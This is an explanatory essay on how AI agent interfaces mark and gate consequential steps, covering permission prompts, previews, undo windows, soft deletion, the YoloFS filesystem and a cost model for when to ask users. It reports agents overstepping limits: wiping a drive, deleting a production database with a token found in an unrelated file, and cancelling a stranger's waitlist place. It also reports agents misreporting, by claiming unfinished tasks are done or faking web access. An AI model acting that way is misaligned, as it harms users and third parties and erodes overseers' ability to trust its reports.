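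An editable draft shows the actual words of a message. If the user presses "Send", nothing goes out before that click, and the user has had the whole text in view. Drafts are weaker at showing details outside the text, such as the recipients, so a good reply can go to the entire team because the agent chose "reply all". Drafts can also mislead when the agent sends the message. If the user softens a sentence in the box and then types "OK, send it", the agent could still send the harsher version from its own context unless the application passes the edit back to it.

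Some panes look like drafts but change the actual file. Anthropic says its connectors for Google Docs, Sheets and Slides let users edit files live in a pane beside the chat while Claude works in the same file. Each edit takes effect as soon as it is made, so colleagues who share the file can read a half-finished paragraph before the user has decided to keep it.

A preview comes later than a plan, just before the commit point, and covers more than a draft. An email preview should show the recipient's address as well as the display name, since two contacts may share a name, along with the full text and any attachments. A calendar preview should show whether the change affects one meeting or the whole series, and who will be notified. A purchase preview should show the total including fees, the quantity, the card and the delivery address.

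Previews usually fail by leaving something out. A list shortened to "Dana and 11 others" is accurate, but the user can't see that one of the eleven is a client. A price can change between the preview and the order. A preview can also show a tool call accurately but in a form the user can't understand, for example with an event's 26-character identifier instead of its title.

### The permission prompt

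Users can miss a preview, but a permission prompt holds the tool call until the user allows or denies it. The most detailed published pattern for such prompts is probably Cloudscape Design System's *User authorized actions* (2025, last updated September 2026), Amazon's guidance for products in which AI runs tools and commands.

In that pattern, a box appears above the text field with a title such as "Allow npm test?" (a command that runs a program's tests). Below the title, the box shows a short description, an expandable section with the call's exact inputs, and a selector for how long the permission lasts (this time, this chat, or always). The interface shouldn't preselect the approve button for risky operations, since a stray press of Enter could confirm one. If the user never answers, the request should expire and the agent should report that nothing ran.

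One-time actions, such as releasing a new version of a website, get a card without the duration selector. In Amazon's example, the user sees that traffic will move to the new version over about ten minutes and that they can go back to the old one for 24 hours. Irreversible actions take more effort to approve, because their cards have either a field for typing a confirmation or a warning that lists what the action will affect.

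The guidance is sensible, but it doesn't specify who writes the description. One example describes a tool as read-only. If the model wrote that description or copied it from the tool's developer, it is an unverified claim, much like the Model Context Protocol's read-only labels. The pattern also puts the actual inputs in an expandable section that is closed by default. That hardly matters for a test command, but the address and text of an email should appear at the top.

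The order matters because many people don't read the whole card. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 about working with AI agents. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission requests, 47.7% believed they read them carefully and 33.6% said they skim. About a quarter focus on the command or title. These are self-reports, so people probably read less carefully than they say. Experiments have tested more directly whether prompts stop wrong actions.

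If a user chooses "Allow for this chat" in the duration selector, the permission covers every later use of the same tool. A user who grants it while the agent is writing to Dana also allows the agent to email Dana's manager. A narrower option, such as "this recipient, this chat", would match what most people think they are agreeing to, but it would require more prompts.

Denying a request can be just as ambiguous. An interviewee in Salerno and colleagues' study refused several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex stopped asking but kept working, and the interviewee felt it had found a way around the refusals. Salerno and colleagues suggest that tools should let people distinguish "not this action" from "not this approach". Someone who refuses to let an agent email Dana may object to the wording, or may not want Dana contacted at all, even by calendar invitation.

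### Activity displays and receipts

While an agent works, the interface may show a running list of steps or mark the tab that the agent is using. The user can then see where the agent is and roughly what it is doing, but a step often appears only as it takes effect. Yue could see her agent trashing email but couldn't stop it from her phone. OpenAI's retired agent partly addressed this problem with "watch mode", which required the user to supervise it on certain sites.

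Activity displays can also mix two kinds of evidence, a list of calls from the software and reasoning from the model. Printing both in the same small grey type hides that difference. In the survey, 42.1% of practitioners said they sometimes cut short or skip reviewing the reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information. One interviewee found that the reasoning disappeared once the final answer arrived, which was when there would have been time to read it.

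A receipt such as "Moved to Thursday, 2 pm. Emailed Dana. Undo." comes after the commit point. It can record what happened rather than what somebody intended if the application writes it from the service's reply. Google warns that Gemini in Chrome may say a task is done when it isn't, so a closing message from the model doesn't count as a receipt.

Cloudscape recommends leaving a label in the conversation after each request, such as "Approved", "Rejected", "Approved automatically" or "Request expired". "Approved automatically" is useful because it shows users when the agent is using a permission they gave earlier. But these labels record only the decision, and a call can fail after approval, so the user also needs a second line with the result.

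The undo button can also mislead people. It may move the meeting back to 3 pm today while Dana still has an email about Thursday. A receipt that lists the calendar change and the email separately, with "Undo" beside only the first, would at least show that the button doesn't reverse both.

### When there is no screen

Voice assistants can now start tasks. In August 2026, Thurrott reported that Gemini Live, Google's voice assistant, could hand a multi-step request to the company's Spark agent, which continues in the background after the app closes. OpenAI's voice feature also works with connected apps, and existing permissions still apply, according to OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT*.

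In speech, the agent's wording is again the main signal, and it is harder to catch. "I'd move it", "I'll move it" and "I've moved it" differ by only a consonant or two, which is easy to miss over a running tap. The user also can't look back at a recipient's name. A listener might remember "Dana, Thursday, two o'clock" but won't remember twelve guests or three paragraphs of email.

The user's replies are also less clear. People say "yeah" and "okay" to show that they are listening, and an assistant that has just described a change could take either word as approval. Asking for a specific word, such as "send", would reduce the risk.

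The model and the software can stay separate even without a screen. After the model has prepared a call, the application can read the inputs aloud from a fixed template, in a different voice or after a tone: "Email to Dana Whitlock. Nine words. Sending when you say 'send'." Sarter and Woods suggested using sound to signal mode changes because pilots' eyes were already busy. For anything longer, the assistant could put the preview on the user's phone and wait, which is slower but gives the user something to check. In either case, a written receipt is worth keeping because the user may later want to know what they agreed to.

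### How current products mark the crossing

As of late 2026, the documentation for the major assistants describes broadly similar protections for everyday tasks, but the products differ in whether the user or the agent takes the final step.

| Product | Email | Calendar | Purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Shows an approval card, unless the user's permission level covers the action | Same card; invitations are among the actions that may need extra review | The cloud browser asks in chat before a booking or payment |
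| Claude, with Google connectors | Asks before sending, replying or forwarding by default; may send unasked in Auto mode | Asks before each change by default; may act unasked in Auto mode | These connectors have no tool for buying |
| Gemini in Chrome | Aims to ask before sending | Aims to ask before scheduling | May have the user complete the payment |

ChatGPT has four permission levels for connected apps: ask about everything, allow reading, allow low-risk actions, or allow all supported actions. The standard account-wide selector doesn't include the last level, though it may be available for a single app. ChatGPT may also deny some sensitive actions without showing the user a card.

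In Claude, the important distinction is between Auto mode, where actions can run without approval unless an automated check flags them, and everything else. Anthropic states that the check can miss risky actions. Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors* adds that on company plans the owner decides whether members may let Claude send emails without approval. Claude may therefore handle the same request differently depending on who employs the user. Anthropic's announcement of Gmail sending, quoted in TechRadar's *I would rather use my own head than to let Claude reply*, told users "You control when it needs your approval", which is only partly true for an employee.

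Google's way of handling payments is the clearest of the three when it works. Gemini may ask the user to take over the tab and finish the transaction. The shop's checkout page then serves as the preview and the user's click as the commit point, so the user doesn't have to trust the agent's account of the price. But Google says only that Gemini "may" hand over, and it lists buying something without permission among the mistakes Gemini could make. Google's *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps* warns that on phones, too, Gemini could place an order without confirmation.

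A handover also requires an interface that lets the user take control. In MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature*, ChatGPT's browser prompted the reviewer to take over, but the screen was sometimes frozen.

Users of browser agents could easily confuse permission to open a site with approval to act on it. By default, ChatGPT asks before it opens a new website in the cloud browser, but OpenAI keeps that permission separate from approval for consequential actions. Someone who has clicked "allow" for a grocery site might reasonably believe they have already given all the permission needed, and then be surprised by a second request at checkout, or by the lack of one if the agent fails to recognise the checkout.

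All of these signals work only if someone is there to see them. ChatGPT can keep working in its cloud browser after the user shuts the computer, pausing when it needs an answer. According to OpenAI, it can also start work when an email arrives in a connected Gmail account, without a message from the user. Google's Spark agent asks before each task that involves web browsing, but it might move to a remote browser if the user's device becomes unavailable, according to Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps*. Scheduled actions are the hardest case. If one runs while the user is offline, the user may be unable to stop an unintended task, according to Google's *Use Gemini Agent for multi-step tasks in Gemini Apps*.

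Microsoft's coding products make some of the same distinctions. Salerno and colleagues note that the command-line version of GitHub Copilot distinguishes approving one action from granting permission for a session or longer. GitHub's coding agent can save changes to its own branch but can't push them directly to the project's main version. This moves the important commit point to a later step, as a private drafts folder does for email.

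### What people believe the assistant can do

Interface signals add to what users already believe about an agent, and those beliefs are often unreliable. O'Brien and colleagues studied what people expected of a free chatbot between April 2023 and May 2024. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and could only exchange text. The researchers used models to search 11,429 conversations about the programming language Python for requests that seemed to assume an ability the chatbot lacked, then reviewed the flagged conversations by hand. They found 450 conversations with such requests. In 221 of these, the user expected the chatbot to read a web page or another online resource, and in 84 the user wanted it to run code.

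The chatbot explicitly refused in only 30.7% of the 450 conversations, and it refused less often when the result was easier to fake. It refused in 62.9% of conversations with requests for pictures, sound and other output it couldn't produce, but in 25.3% of those with requests for internet access, where it could summarise a page it had never opened just by writing plausible text.

People may learn less from such faked successes. O'Brien and colleagues used internet addresses as a rough stand-in for individual users. That mistake recurred in more than one conversation for 18% of the 144 addresses behind the web-access requests, but for none of the addresses behind requests for pictures and other non-text output. Visible failures may have corrected people's beliefs, but O'Brien and colleagues point out that people who got an obvious refusal may instead have stopped using the chatbot.

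These were old models without tools, so the figures are weak evidence of how often a current assistant invents an action. The underlying problem has arguably become harder, because an assistant that can send email in one account but not in another looks the same in both. O'Brien and colleagues argue for showing capabilities outside the conversation, such as with icons or a standard list, and suggest that marking missing abilities may matter more than marking present ones. A note that the assistant can read your calendar but can't change it would have prevented several of the misunderstandings above.

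The practitioners in Salerno and colleagues' survey had far more experience, and 73.0% of the 115 believed they fully understood what their agents do. Yet 62.6% doubted the actions that agents claimed to be taking, so at least 41 people gave both answers. Someone can understand how an agent works in general and still distrust a particular report from it. But the interviews suggest that some of the confidence is weak. Almost half of the interviewees described their understanding as partial or absent, and several felt sure only about what they could see, such as changed files and logs.

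In the survey, 57.9% of the programmers wanted a lasting record of what the agent had done, and 45.8% wanted to see more clearly what it had accessed. The respondents volunteered, mostly through professional contacts and online communities, so the percentages may not hold for programmers in general, let alone for people who use an assistant to rearrange meetings. Unlike email users, programmers also routinely keep old versions of their files and can compare them with the new ones.

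One interviewee relied on backups and a version history to make mistakes recoverable. Salerno and colleagues conclude that a permission prompt should show whether the user can reverse an action, and how. To show this, the software has to determine both before the action runs.

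## What makes a step reversible

In April 2026, customers of Railway, a company that hosts databases and websites, had 48 hours to undo the deletion of a database if they used the web dashboard. If they sent the same instruction through Railway's API, the interface meant for other software, Railway erased the data at once. After one customer lost a database this way, a Railway employee replied in *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on the company's support forum, that the 48-hour window covered only the dashboard. A permission prompt that described the deletion as reversible would have been accurate for the dashboard but false for the API.

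Whether a step is reversible depends on who tries to undo it, when they try, and how much effort and money it takes. A step is reversible for someone who has the access to restore the earlier state and can do so in a known time, with a known amount of effort and money that they could reasonably bear. The period during which they can do this is their undo window.

A step can become harder to undo suddenly or gradually. With Railway's dashboard, a customer can get a database back with one click until the 48 hours run out, and then can't get it back at all. Moving the meeting with Dana back to 3 pm today takes one edit in the first minute. An hour later, Dana may have promised the slot to someone else, and once 3 pm has passed, nobody can restore the original meeting.

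### Exact undo, compensation and neither

Exact undo restores the earlier state so completely that nothing later depends on the step having happened. For example, renaming a private file can be undone exactly by changing the name back, provided no other program tried to access the file in between.

Compensation is a second action that offsets the first without erasing it, such as a refund or a correction email. A single change can need both kinds of reversal. If the agent moved the meeting and Google emailed Dana, moving it back is an exact undo for the user's calendar, but Dana only gets a second email contradicting the first.

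Redoing lost work is also compensation, and it can be very expensive. According to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, an agent with access to a production server wiped a finished season and months of work. If the footage survives, the editors can cut the season again, but they will miss the release date.

Some steps allow neither kind of reversal, and disclosure is the clearest case. A recipient who has read a message still knows what it said, even if the sender deletes it from the recipient's mailbox. An apology may repair the relationship, but it doesn't remove that knowledge. This also applies to what an agent reads. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* that an agent can't unread a secret.

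People can sometimes make disclosed information useless. If an agent posts a password in a public forum, the owner can change it, and the old one will no longer open anything for whoever copied it. There is no similar remedy if an agent reveals Dana's chemotherapy in a web search.

### Everyday steps compared

The table assumes an ordinary personal account and a user who notices the step in time.

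| Step | Who can undo it | Until when | Cost | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saving a private draft | The user | Any time before sending | A click | At most an old version |
| Moving a meeting without notifying guests | The organiser | Until someone fills the old slot or it passes | One edit | Guests may have seen the new time |
| Moving a meeting and notifying guests | The organiser | The same | One edit and a second notice | Two emails, and any plans guests changed |
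| Sending an email with a send delay | The user, in the mail app | Up to 30 seconds in Gmail | A click | Nothing outside the account |
| Deleting an email to the trash | The user | 30 days in Gmail, unless someone empties the trash | A few clicks | Any reply missed in the meantime |
| Deleting permanently | Whoever holds another copy | As long as that copy lasts | Minutes to days, sometimes a fee | A gap since the last copy |
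| Paying a shop by card | The seller, or sometimes the card issuer | The seller's or issuer's deadline | Effort, waiting, perhaps a fee | A record of the payment and the refund |
| Posting publicly | The user can delete the post | Any time | A click | Copies, and what readers remember |
| Starting a deployment (releasing new software) | Someone with release access | While the old version is available | Minutes, plus repairs to data | Whatever the new version sent, charged or overwrote |

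Only the private draft and the delayed email can be undone almost exactly in every case. During the delay, the mail service hasn't sent the email, so pressing "Undo" cancels the action before its commit point. After the delay, the user can only write to the recipient again.

Deleting the public post takes about as much effort as deleting the draft, but the results differ, as the last column shows. An interface that puts an "Undo" button beside both would therefore mislead users about the result, even though the button would delete either one.

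Payments vary too much to be labeled simply reversible or irreversible. A seller may readily refund an unopened book but refuse to refund a concert ticket, and a bank transfer is usually harder to recover than a card payment. Timing also matters. If an agent orders eggs, the customer can easily cancel before a shopper picks the order, but undoing the purchase is harder after delivery.

Switching a deployment back to the old version is often quick, but if the new version emailed 500 customers in its first ten minutes, switching back doesn't retract those emails.

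### A drive deleted past the recycle bin

On 27 November 2025, the AI agent in Google's programming tool Antigravity emptied a designer's D: drive. The designer had asked it to clear one project's cache, a folder of temporary files. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1433* (2026), the agent ran "rmdir /s /q d:\", which deletes everything on the drive.

The Register's *Google Antigravity vibe-codes user's entire drive out of existence* (2025) reported that the deletion bypassed the Recycle Bin. The Windows rmdir command always does this. How-To Geek's account, also held in the AI Incident Database, wrongly blames the "/q" option, which only suppresses the confirmation prompt. As with Railway, whether the deletion could be undone depended on how it was done, since the same folder deleted by hand in the Windows file manager would normally have gone to the bin.

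The agent also didn't need confirmation to run terminal commands, because the designer was using Turbo mode (PiunikaWeb, 2025). After the deletion, the agent apologised and suggested recovery software, according to TechRadar's *Google’s Antigravity AI deleted a developer’s drive and then apologized*. Such software can sometimes work because deleting a file often removes only the system's record of where the contents are, and the contents remain until something overwrites them. The designer said recovery largely failed.

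However, he had backed up most of his work on another drive, PiunikaWeb reported, so his loss was only partial. A user without a backup would have lost everything to the same command, and the agent had no evident way to determine whether a backup existed.

### A database deleted in nine seconds

PocketOS makes software for car rental businesses and kept its database on Railway. In April 2026, an agent in Cursor, an AI programming tool, deleted that database and its backups in about nine seconds while doing routine development work. Ticong (2026), in *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After ‘Guessing Instead Of Verifying’*, reported founder Jer Crane's account that the agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had found an API token, which works like a password for software, in an unrelated file. Wang and colleagues add that PocketOS had obtained the token to manage web domains, but it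 could also be used to delete live data.

Several ways to undo the deletion failed at once. The agent had used the API, so the dashboard's 48-hour window didn't apply. The backups didn't help because Railway kept them in the same storage volume as the database. According to *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, a repost of Crane's account, his company's latest recoverable backup was three months old, and more than 30 hours after the deletion Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover anything newer.

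Railway eventually recovered the data, Tom's Hardware reported, so the deletion was irreversible for the agent and for PocketOS, but not for Railway's engineers. Customers can't count on such a recovery. The customer in the forum thread asked whether any copy survived and was told that an API deletion was immediate and permanent. Crane had publicly contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. His speed or the publicity may have helped, or the two cases may have differed technically.

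Railway (2026) has since changed the API so that deletions made through it also wait 48 hours. The same command from the agent would now be easier to reverse.

### A place on a waitlist

Andrew Bird, a gym member in Australia, used an OpenClaw agent to book popular classes. When he asked whether it could move him up a waitlist, it found that the booking system let one customer cancel another's place. The agent removed the person in first position and reported that Bird had moved from fourth to third. When he asked it to reverse this, it replied, "Bad news – I can't add them back", as quoted by Information Age.

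Conduction, a software company, describes a system that checked who was allowed to join a list but not who was allowed to cancel. The agent could therefore take a stranger off the list but had no authority to put them back. Before removing anyone, it could have checked whether it was also allowed to add people back. Instead, it removed the person at the top of the list and told Bird that it had "tested this" on them.

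Gym staff could perhaps have restored the place by hand until the class filled or began. The stranger could presumably have rejoined at the back of the queue, if they had noticed. The burden of undoing the step fell on people who had never used the agent and may not have known it existed.

Nearly all the evidence for this is Bird's word and his conversation with the agent. He works for a company that sells AI products, and Information Age noted that many readers doubted the story. His own account, *When my AI agent hacked my gym, Mythos stopped feeling theoretical*, describes the agent's ability to cancel other people's reservations but doesn't mention the failed attempt to restore one. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1642* (2026) and an advisory from Australia's signals intelligence agency, ASD (2026), both mention the failure, but the advisory only summarises press reports.

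### How often people get things back

Zhong and colleagues offer the best available numbers on how often file damage by coding agents can be undone. They collected 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents misusing files or being open to such misuse. Of these, 207 described actual harm or a demonstrated attack. Among reports that made clear whether recovery was possible, 31% described damage that was easy to repair and 29% described damage that took substantial effort. The remaining 40% were unrecoverable, with total loss in 23% and partial loss in 17%.

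People rarely file public reports about mistakes they fixed quickly, so 40% is almost certainly too high for agents' mistakes in general. The causes of loss are more informative than the rate. Total losses included personal files with no backup, and partial losses included work that programmers hadn't yet saved to their version history.

The reports also bear on how long an undo window should be. Where Zhong and colleagues could tell when users noticed the harm, 83% noticed immediately, 10% noticed later and 8% hadn't noticed at all. The unnoticed cases came from security researchers' reports and mostly involved silent theft of passwords and keys. A short undo window would be enough for most users who noticed immediately, but it wouldn't help those who hadn't noticed.

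### Building the way back in advance

A snapshot is a saved copy of the state of things at one moment. It protects against many mistakes because nobody has to predict them, but it can restore only what it includes. Git, which most programmers use to keep old versions of their code, tracks selected files within a project. Zhong and colleagues found that 42% of the harm reached beyond the project, affecting things such as system settings and personal documents. Git also keeps its history in an ordinary folder, which an agent can delete. A snapshot of a whole disk covers more, but restoring it may erase the user's work since the snapshot.

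Soft deletion hides an item and schedules its destruction for later. Abdelwahab explains on Railway's blog that the company's software now delays deletion by default and schedules the database's storage to be deleted when the delay ends. To cancel, an administrator opens a link that Railway sends by email. While deletion is pending, the data survive but the storage stays frozen, according to a reply from Railway's support bot in *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected*. PocketOS's customers would therefore still have lost service during those hours. In effect, a soft deletion has two commit points, one when the service stops and one when the data disappear, and the undo window covers only the second.

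A 48-hour window for undoing a step helps only if someone with permission to undo it is available. If the only administrator goes away on Friday evening without checking email, the window can expire unused. Roboflow's *Soft delete for projects, versions, and Workflows* describes a longer window for customers who train image-recognition models. Deleted projects stay in the trash for 30 days, and permissions determine who can restore them. Emptying the trash ends the window early. Deleting a project also cancels any training still running, and restoring the project wouldn't recover the lost time.

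Long retention can also expose deleted files. Someone who asks an agent to delete a passport scan may want it gone today, but a 30-day trash folder keeps it available to anyone who gets into the account.

A send delay is the simplest technique. It suits mistakes that people spot the moment they press "Send", such as a missing attachment. It does little when an agent sends email at 3 am, because nobody is watching during the 30-second delay.

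Staging keeps proposed changes separate until the user commits them, as a draft does for an email. It is a stronger safeguard than a plan because the user can inspect the actual result instead of a forecast. But staged changes can become outdated. If an agent stages a Thursday meeting without reserving the hour, an invitee may accept another invitation before the user commits. Reserving the hour could prevent this, but the hold is itself an action taken before the user commits.

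When steps must take effect one by one, designers can pair each with a compensating transaction, a prepared step that offsets it. Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described this approach for databases in "Sagas" (1987). A job consists of steps T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ, with compensations C₁, C₂ and so on. If the job fails after step j, the system runs Cⱼ first and works back to C₁, so the sequence is

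T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁.

Suppose the agent moves the meeting with Dana, books a restaurant table with a $40 deposit and is about to email her when the user cancels the whole task. The system cancels the table and then moves the meeting back. If the restaurant keeps deposits, the user still loses $40, so the plan has to account for the restaurant's terms as well as include a way to cancel. The email has no good compensation, which is a reason to send it last. Each compensation needs its own permission, as the waitlist case showed, so the agent should confirm that it can run Cⱼ before it runs Tⱼ.

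### What tool labels can and can't tell an application

To treat reversible and irreversible steps differently, an application has to tell them apart. The Model Context Protocol's read-only label is one of four that seem to help.

| Label | Value if the developer leaves it out | Meaning when true |
|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | False | The tool doesn't change its environment |
| destructiveHint | True | Its changes may delete or overwrite, instead of only adding |
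| idempotentHint | False | Repeating a call with the same inputs changes nothing further |
| openWorldHint | True | It deals with an open-ended outside world, such as the web |

The second and third labels matter only for tools that aren't read-only. The defaults are all cautious.

None of the four labels describes reversibility. A tool that sends email only adds something, so its developer could correctly label it non-destructive, yet nobody can retrieve the message once the recipient has read it. A tool that moves email to the trash might be labeled destructive even though the user has 30 days to recover the mail. An application that asked for approval only before destructive calls would interrupt the user before trashing an email but not before sending one. The label for outside contact would apply to the email tool, but also to an ordinary web search.

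The idempotent label covers only whether a step can be repeated without further effect, but that matters for recovery. If the connection drops during a calendar change, the application may have no record of whether the change went through. Setting the meeting to Thursday at 2 a second time does no harm, but creating a new event a second time leaves two events.

All four are only hints, and the specification warns applications not to rely on labels from servers they don't trust. Even an honest developer can label a tool incorrectly. For example, whether a file tool permanently deletes data may depend on whether the user's company keeps old versions, which the developer can't know.

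A label also applies to a whole tool, but reversibility depends on the particular call. This matters most for tools that run commands, like the one Antigravity's agent used, because the same tool can list a folder or erase a drive. Reading the command doesn't always show what it will do. Zhong and colleagues found that short, routine-looking commands can run scripts with any effect. Blocking the usual deletion command also doesn't stop an agent from deleting a file with a line of Python.

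### A filesystem that lets agents undo their mistakes

Zhong and colleagues observe what a command does instead of predicting it. They built YoloFS, a filesystem (the part of an operating system that stores and retrieves files) that sits between a coding agent and the user's real files. When the agent changes a file, YoloFS leaves the original in place, writes the new version to a separate store, and shows the agent that version from then on. If the agent deletes a file, YoloFS only hides it from the agent.

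After each command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and shows the agent which files the command created, changed or deleted. The agent can return to an earlier snapshot and try something else. YoloFS also keeps the abandoned versions, so the agent can go back to them if returning was a mistake, and the user can see what went wrong. At the end, the user reviews the remaining changes and commits or discards them; the agent can't commit them. This review would come too late to stop the agent from reading a secret, so YoloFS blocks access to files the user hasn't cleared until the user answers, and refuses access if no answer comes.

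To test YoloFS, the team wrote 11 small tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage. For example, a program presented as a code checker deleted source files, and a packaging tool deleted the code it had packaged. Without YoloFS, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, let the damage happen in 10 of the 11 tasks and stopped to ask in the other. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight tasks without being told to look for trouble.

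In the other three tasks, the agent saw the changes and took them for part of the job. One setup script had overwritten a project's settings, and the agent judged this "safe and expected". YoloFS still held the original files, so the user could have rejected the changes. Zhong and colleagues count these cases as correctable by the user, but no users took part. A person who trusts the agent's summary might well press "commit".

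Undo also reduced interruptions. On 112 routine file tasks, Claude Code with YoloFS succeeded 99% of the time and required user input an average of 0.4 times per task, compared with 98% and 0.9 times without it. OpenAI's Codex also averaged 0.4 and completed every task, so YoloFS isn't the only way to reduce interruptions. But Codex's prompts were less useful in the 11 damaging tasks, because although it prompted the user in all of them, it showed only the command, not its effect on the files. With YoloFS, read and write speeds stayed within about 2% of normal.

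These results are good, but the setting was easy. The damaging tasks used projects of 10 to 41 lines, where two missing files are easy to notice. A real build might change thousands of files, and one wrong deletion would be much harder for an agent or a person to spot. The tests also paired YoloFS with only one model, and eight successes in 11 tasks leave a wide margin of error.

YoloFS can undo only changes to files. If a script uploads a customer list, the agent can restore the files by returning to an earlier snapshot, but the list stays uploaded. For email, calendars and payments, the companies that run those services have to provide the undo, because only they can hold a message, restore a deleted event or return the money.

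## How much friction a step should carry

Friction is effort or delay that a designer deliberately places before a step takes effect, and a permission prompt is the most familiar kind. An agent has less reason to ask before it acts if a mail service holds an email for 30 seconds or a host keeps a deleted database for 48 hours. Every prompt takes the user's time, and whether it is worth that time depends on a few quantities that a designer can at least estimate.

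### When a question is worth asking

Let p be the chance that the user doesn't want the step, L the loss if it runs, d the chance that the user catches it when asked, and c the cost of asking. If the agent acts without asking, the expected loss is p × L. If it asks, the user stops a share d of the unwanted steps, so the expected loss falls to p × (1 − d) × L, but the user pays c every time. Asking therefore pays when

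p × d × L > c.

Horvitz also set thresholds by comparing asking with acting, but he treated the value of asking as fixed. Here that value depends on d, because a person who is asked may approve a mistake.

Suppose an agent is about to email a client. In this invented example, the email has a 2% chance of being wrong, a wrong email would cost $500, and the user catches half of the wrong emails when asked. Asking takes 30 seconds of the user's time, which costs $0.25 at $30 an hour. It saves an average of 0.02 × 0.5 × $500 = $5.00, twenty times its cost, so the agent should ask.

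Undo changes L. Let n be the chance that the user notices the mistake in time to undo it, and R the cost of undoing it. The expected loss from an unwanted step is then

n × R + (1 − n) × L,

which replaces L in the rule. Take an edit to a private draft, with p = 0.05, L = $2, n = 0.9 and R = $0.10. The loss shrinks from $2 to $0.29, and with the same d and c, asking saves 0.05 × 0.5 × $0.29, or less than one cent. The agent shouldn't spend $0.25 of the user's time on it.

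Even without undo, the draft edit wouldn't have justified a prompt, since asking would have saved only five cents. For a step like moving an email to the trash, undo determines whether a prompt is worthwhile. With p = 0.05 and L = $40, asking saves $1.00 without undo, which justifies the prompt. If the user would notice 90% of wrong deletions within the 30 days and restoring a message costs $0.50, the saving falls to about $0.11 and the prompt is no longer worthwhile. But if the agent trashes hundreds of messages at once, the user may notice only 30% of the mistakes. The saving per message then rises to about $0.70, even though the trash folder works the same way.

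### What needless prompts do to necessary ones

So far d has been a constant, as if people read the fiftieth prompt of the day as carefully as the first. If approval fatigue lowers d to 0.17, asking about the client email saves $1.70 instead of $5.00. At d = 0.05 it saves $0.50. Asking still beats not asking, but most of the protection has gone. (These values of d are assumptions too; how often people catch wrong actions is a matter for experiments.)

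A prompt about a draft edit therefore costs more than the time it takes. Suppose each prompt lowers d by 0.002 for the next ten client emails. The extra expected loss is 10 × 0.02 × 0.002 × $500 = $0.20, which brings the prompt's total cost to $0.45, while it saves less than a cent. Whoever adds the prompt probably won't notice the $0.20, because the loss comes later, when someone approves an email without reading it.

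The rule also has an odd result when d is very low. If d is below 0.025, asking about the client email saves less than $0.25, so under the rule the agent should stop asking. Dropping the prompt makes sense, since hardly anyone is reading it, but the email is still just as risky and needs another safeguard, such as a delay or a narrower permission.

### What the rule leaves out

People sometimes refuse steps they would have wanted, perhaps because the card was confusing. If f is the chance of a wrong refusal and B is the value of the lost step, asking costs a further (1 − p) × f × B. With f = 0.02 and B = $10, that is about $0.20 per prompt in the email example, nearly as much as the cost of the user's time. This doesn't change the decision for the client email, but it would rule out many marginal prompts.

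Harm to other people is a harder omission to fix. Andrew Bird lost nothing when his agent removed a stranger from the gym's waitlist, so a rule that counts only the user's losses would never have made the agent ask. A designer can include the stranger's loss in L, but d is then the problem, because a user who has asked to move up the list, as Bird had, has little reason to refuse. Asking the user therefore does little to protect someone whose interests conflict with the user's.

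Some losses can't sensibly be priced. Any dollar figure for the disclosure of Dana's chemotherapy would be a guess presented as a calculation, so it seems better to require permission for such disclosures every time, or to bar the agent from making them. Average losses also leave out differences that people care about. A 2% chance of losing $500 and a 0.02% chance of losing $50,000 both average out to a $10 loss, but someone who would be ruined by losing $50,000 would reasonably want to be asked before the agent takes that risk.

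The rule also treats noticing a mistake later as unrelated to catching it when asked for approval. In practice, the same mistakes are probably easy to spot both times. For example, a meeting moved to the wrong day stands out on an approval card and in the calendar the next morning. In such cases, the rule overstates how much asking for approval helps when the user can already undo the action.

### Where to put checks in a long task

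A mistake in one step of a long task can spoil everything after it. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) extend Horvitz's approach from single decisions to sequences of steps and work out when an agent should pause for the user to check its progress.

In an initial study, eight people supervised existing agents on five tasks, including planning a trip and filling a shopping cart. Seven disliked checking only at the end. The most frequent error was a mismatch between what the agent listed and what it did. In one case, the activity list gave 4 July as the start date, but the screenshot showed 9 July selected.

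Participants mostly handled errors the same way. They looked at the final result, went back through the history from the beginning to find the first wrong step, told the agent how to correct it, and waited while the agent redid the rest. The model counts the time each of these stages takes. If step i succeeds with probability sᵢ and the user has just verified everything up to step i, the chance that the first error comes at step m is

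sᵢ₊₁ × … × sₘ₋₁ × (1 − sₘ).

Checking that all is well takes time, but skipping a check risks a longer search for any error and more work to redo. The algorithm works backwards from the end of the task, finding the next check that minimises the expected total time from each possible starting point.

This assumes that results are clearly right or wrong, that the user doesn't know the task well enough to jump straight to the error, that errors carry forward, and that a successful check clears every earlier step. The first assumption failed even in the small study. One agent chose a hotel that was slightly more expensive but had better transport links, and participants had trouble deciding whether that was a mistake.

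Zhou and colleagues then had 48 people from a university community supervise simulated agents that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Average completion time fell by 13.54%, from 264.7 seconds with a single check at the end to 228.9 seconds with the model's schedule. Intermediate checks cut completion time by about 29% when the agent went wrong early and about 2% when it went wrong in the middle, but added 4.5% when the error came late. Each check was also 38% quicker on average because there was less history to review, and 39 of the 48 participants preferred the intermediate checks.

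The saving would probably be smaller with a reliable agent. The comparison appears to cover only trials in which the agent made an error, and extra checks can only add time when nothing goes wrong. The simulated agents were also weak, with success rates of 87.5% to 93% per step, so only about a third of whole tasks would finish without a mistake. At 99.9% per step, an agent would complete a 16-step task correctly about 98% of the time, and the model would schedule far fewer checks.

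Users' sense of risk is a poor substitute for measured error rates. Many participants considered shopping trivial and expected few checks, but agents often failed at it.

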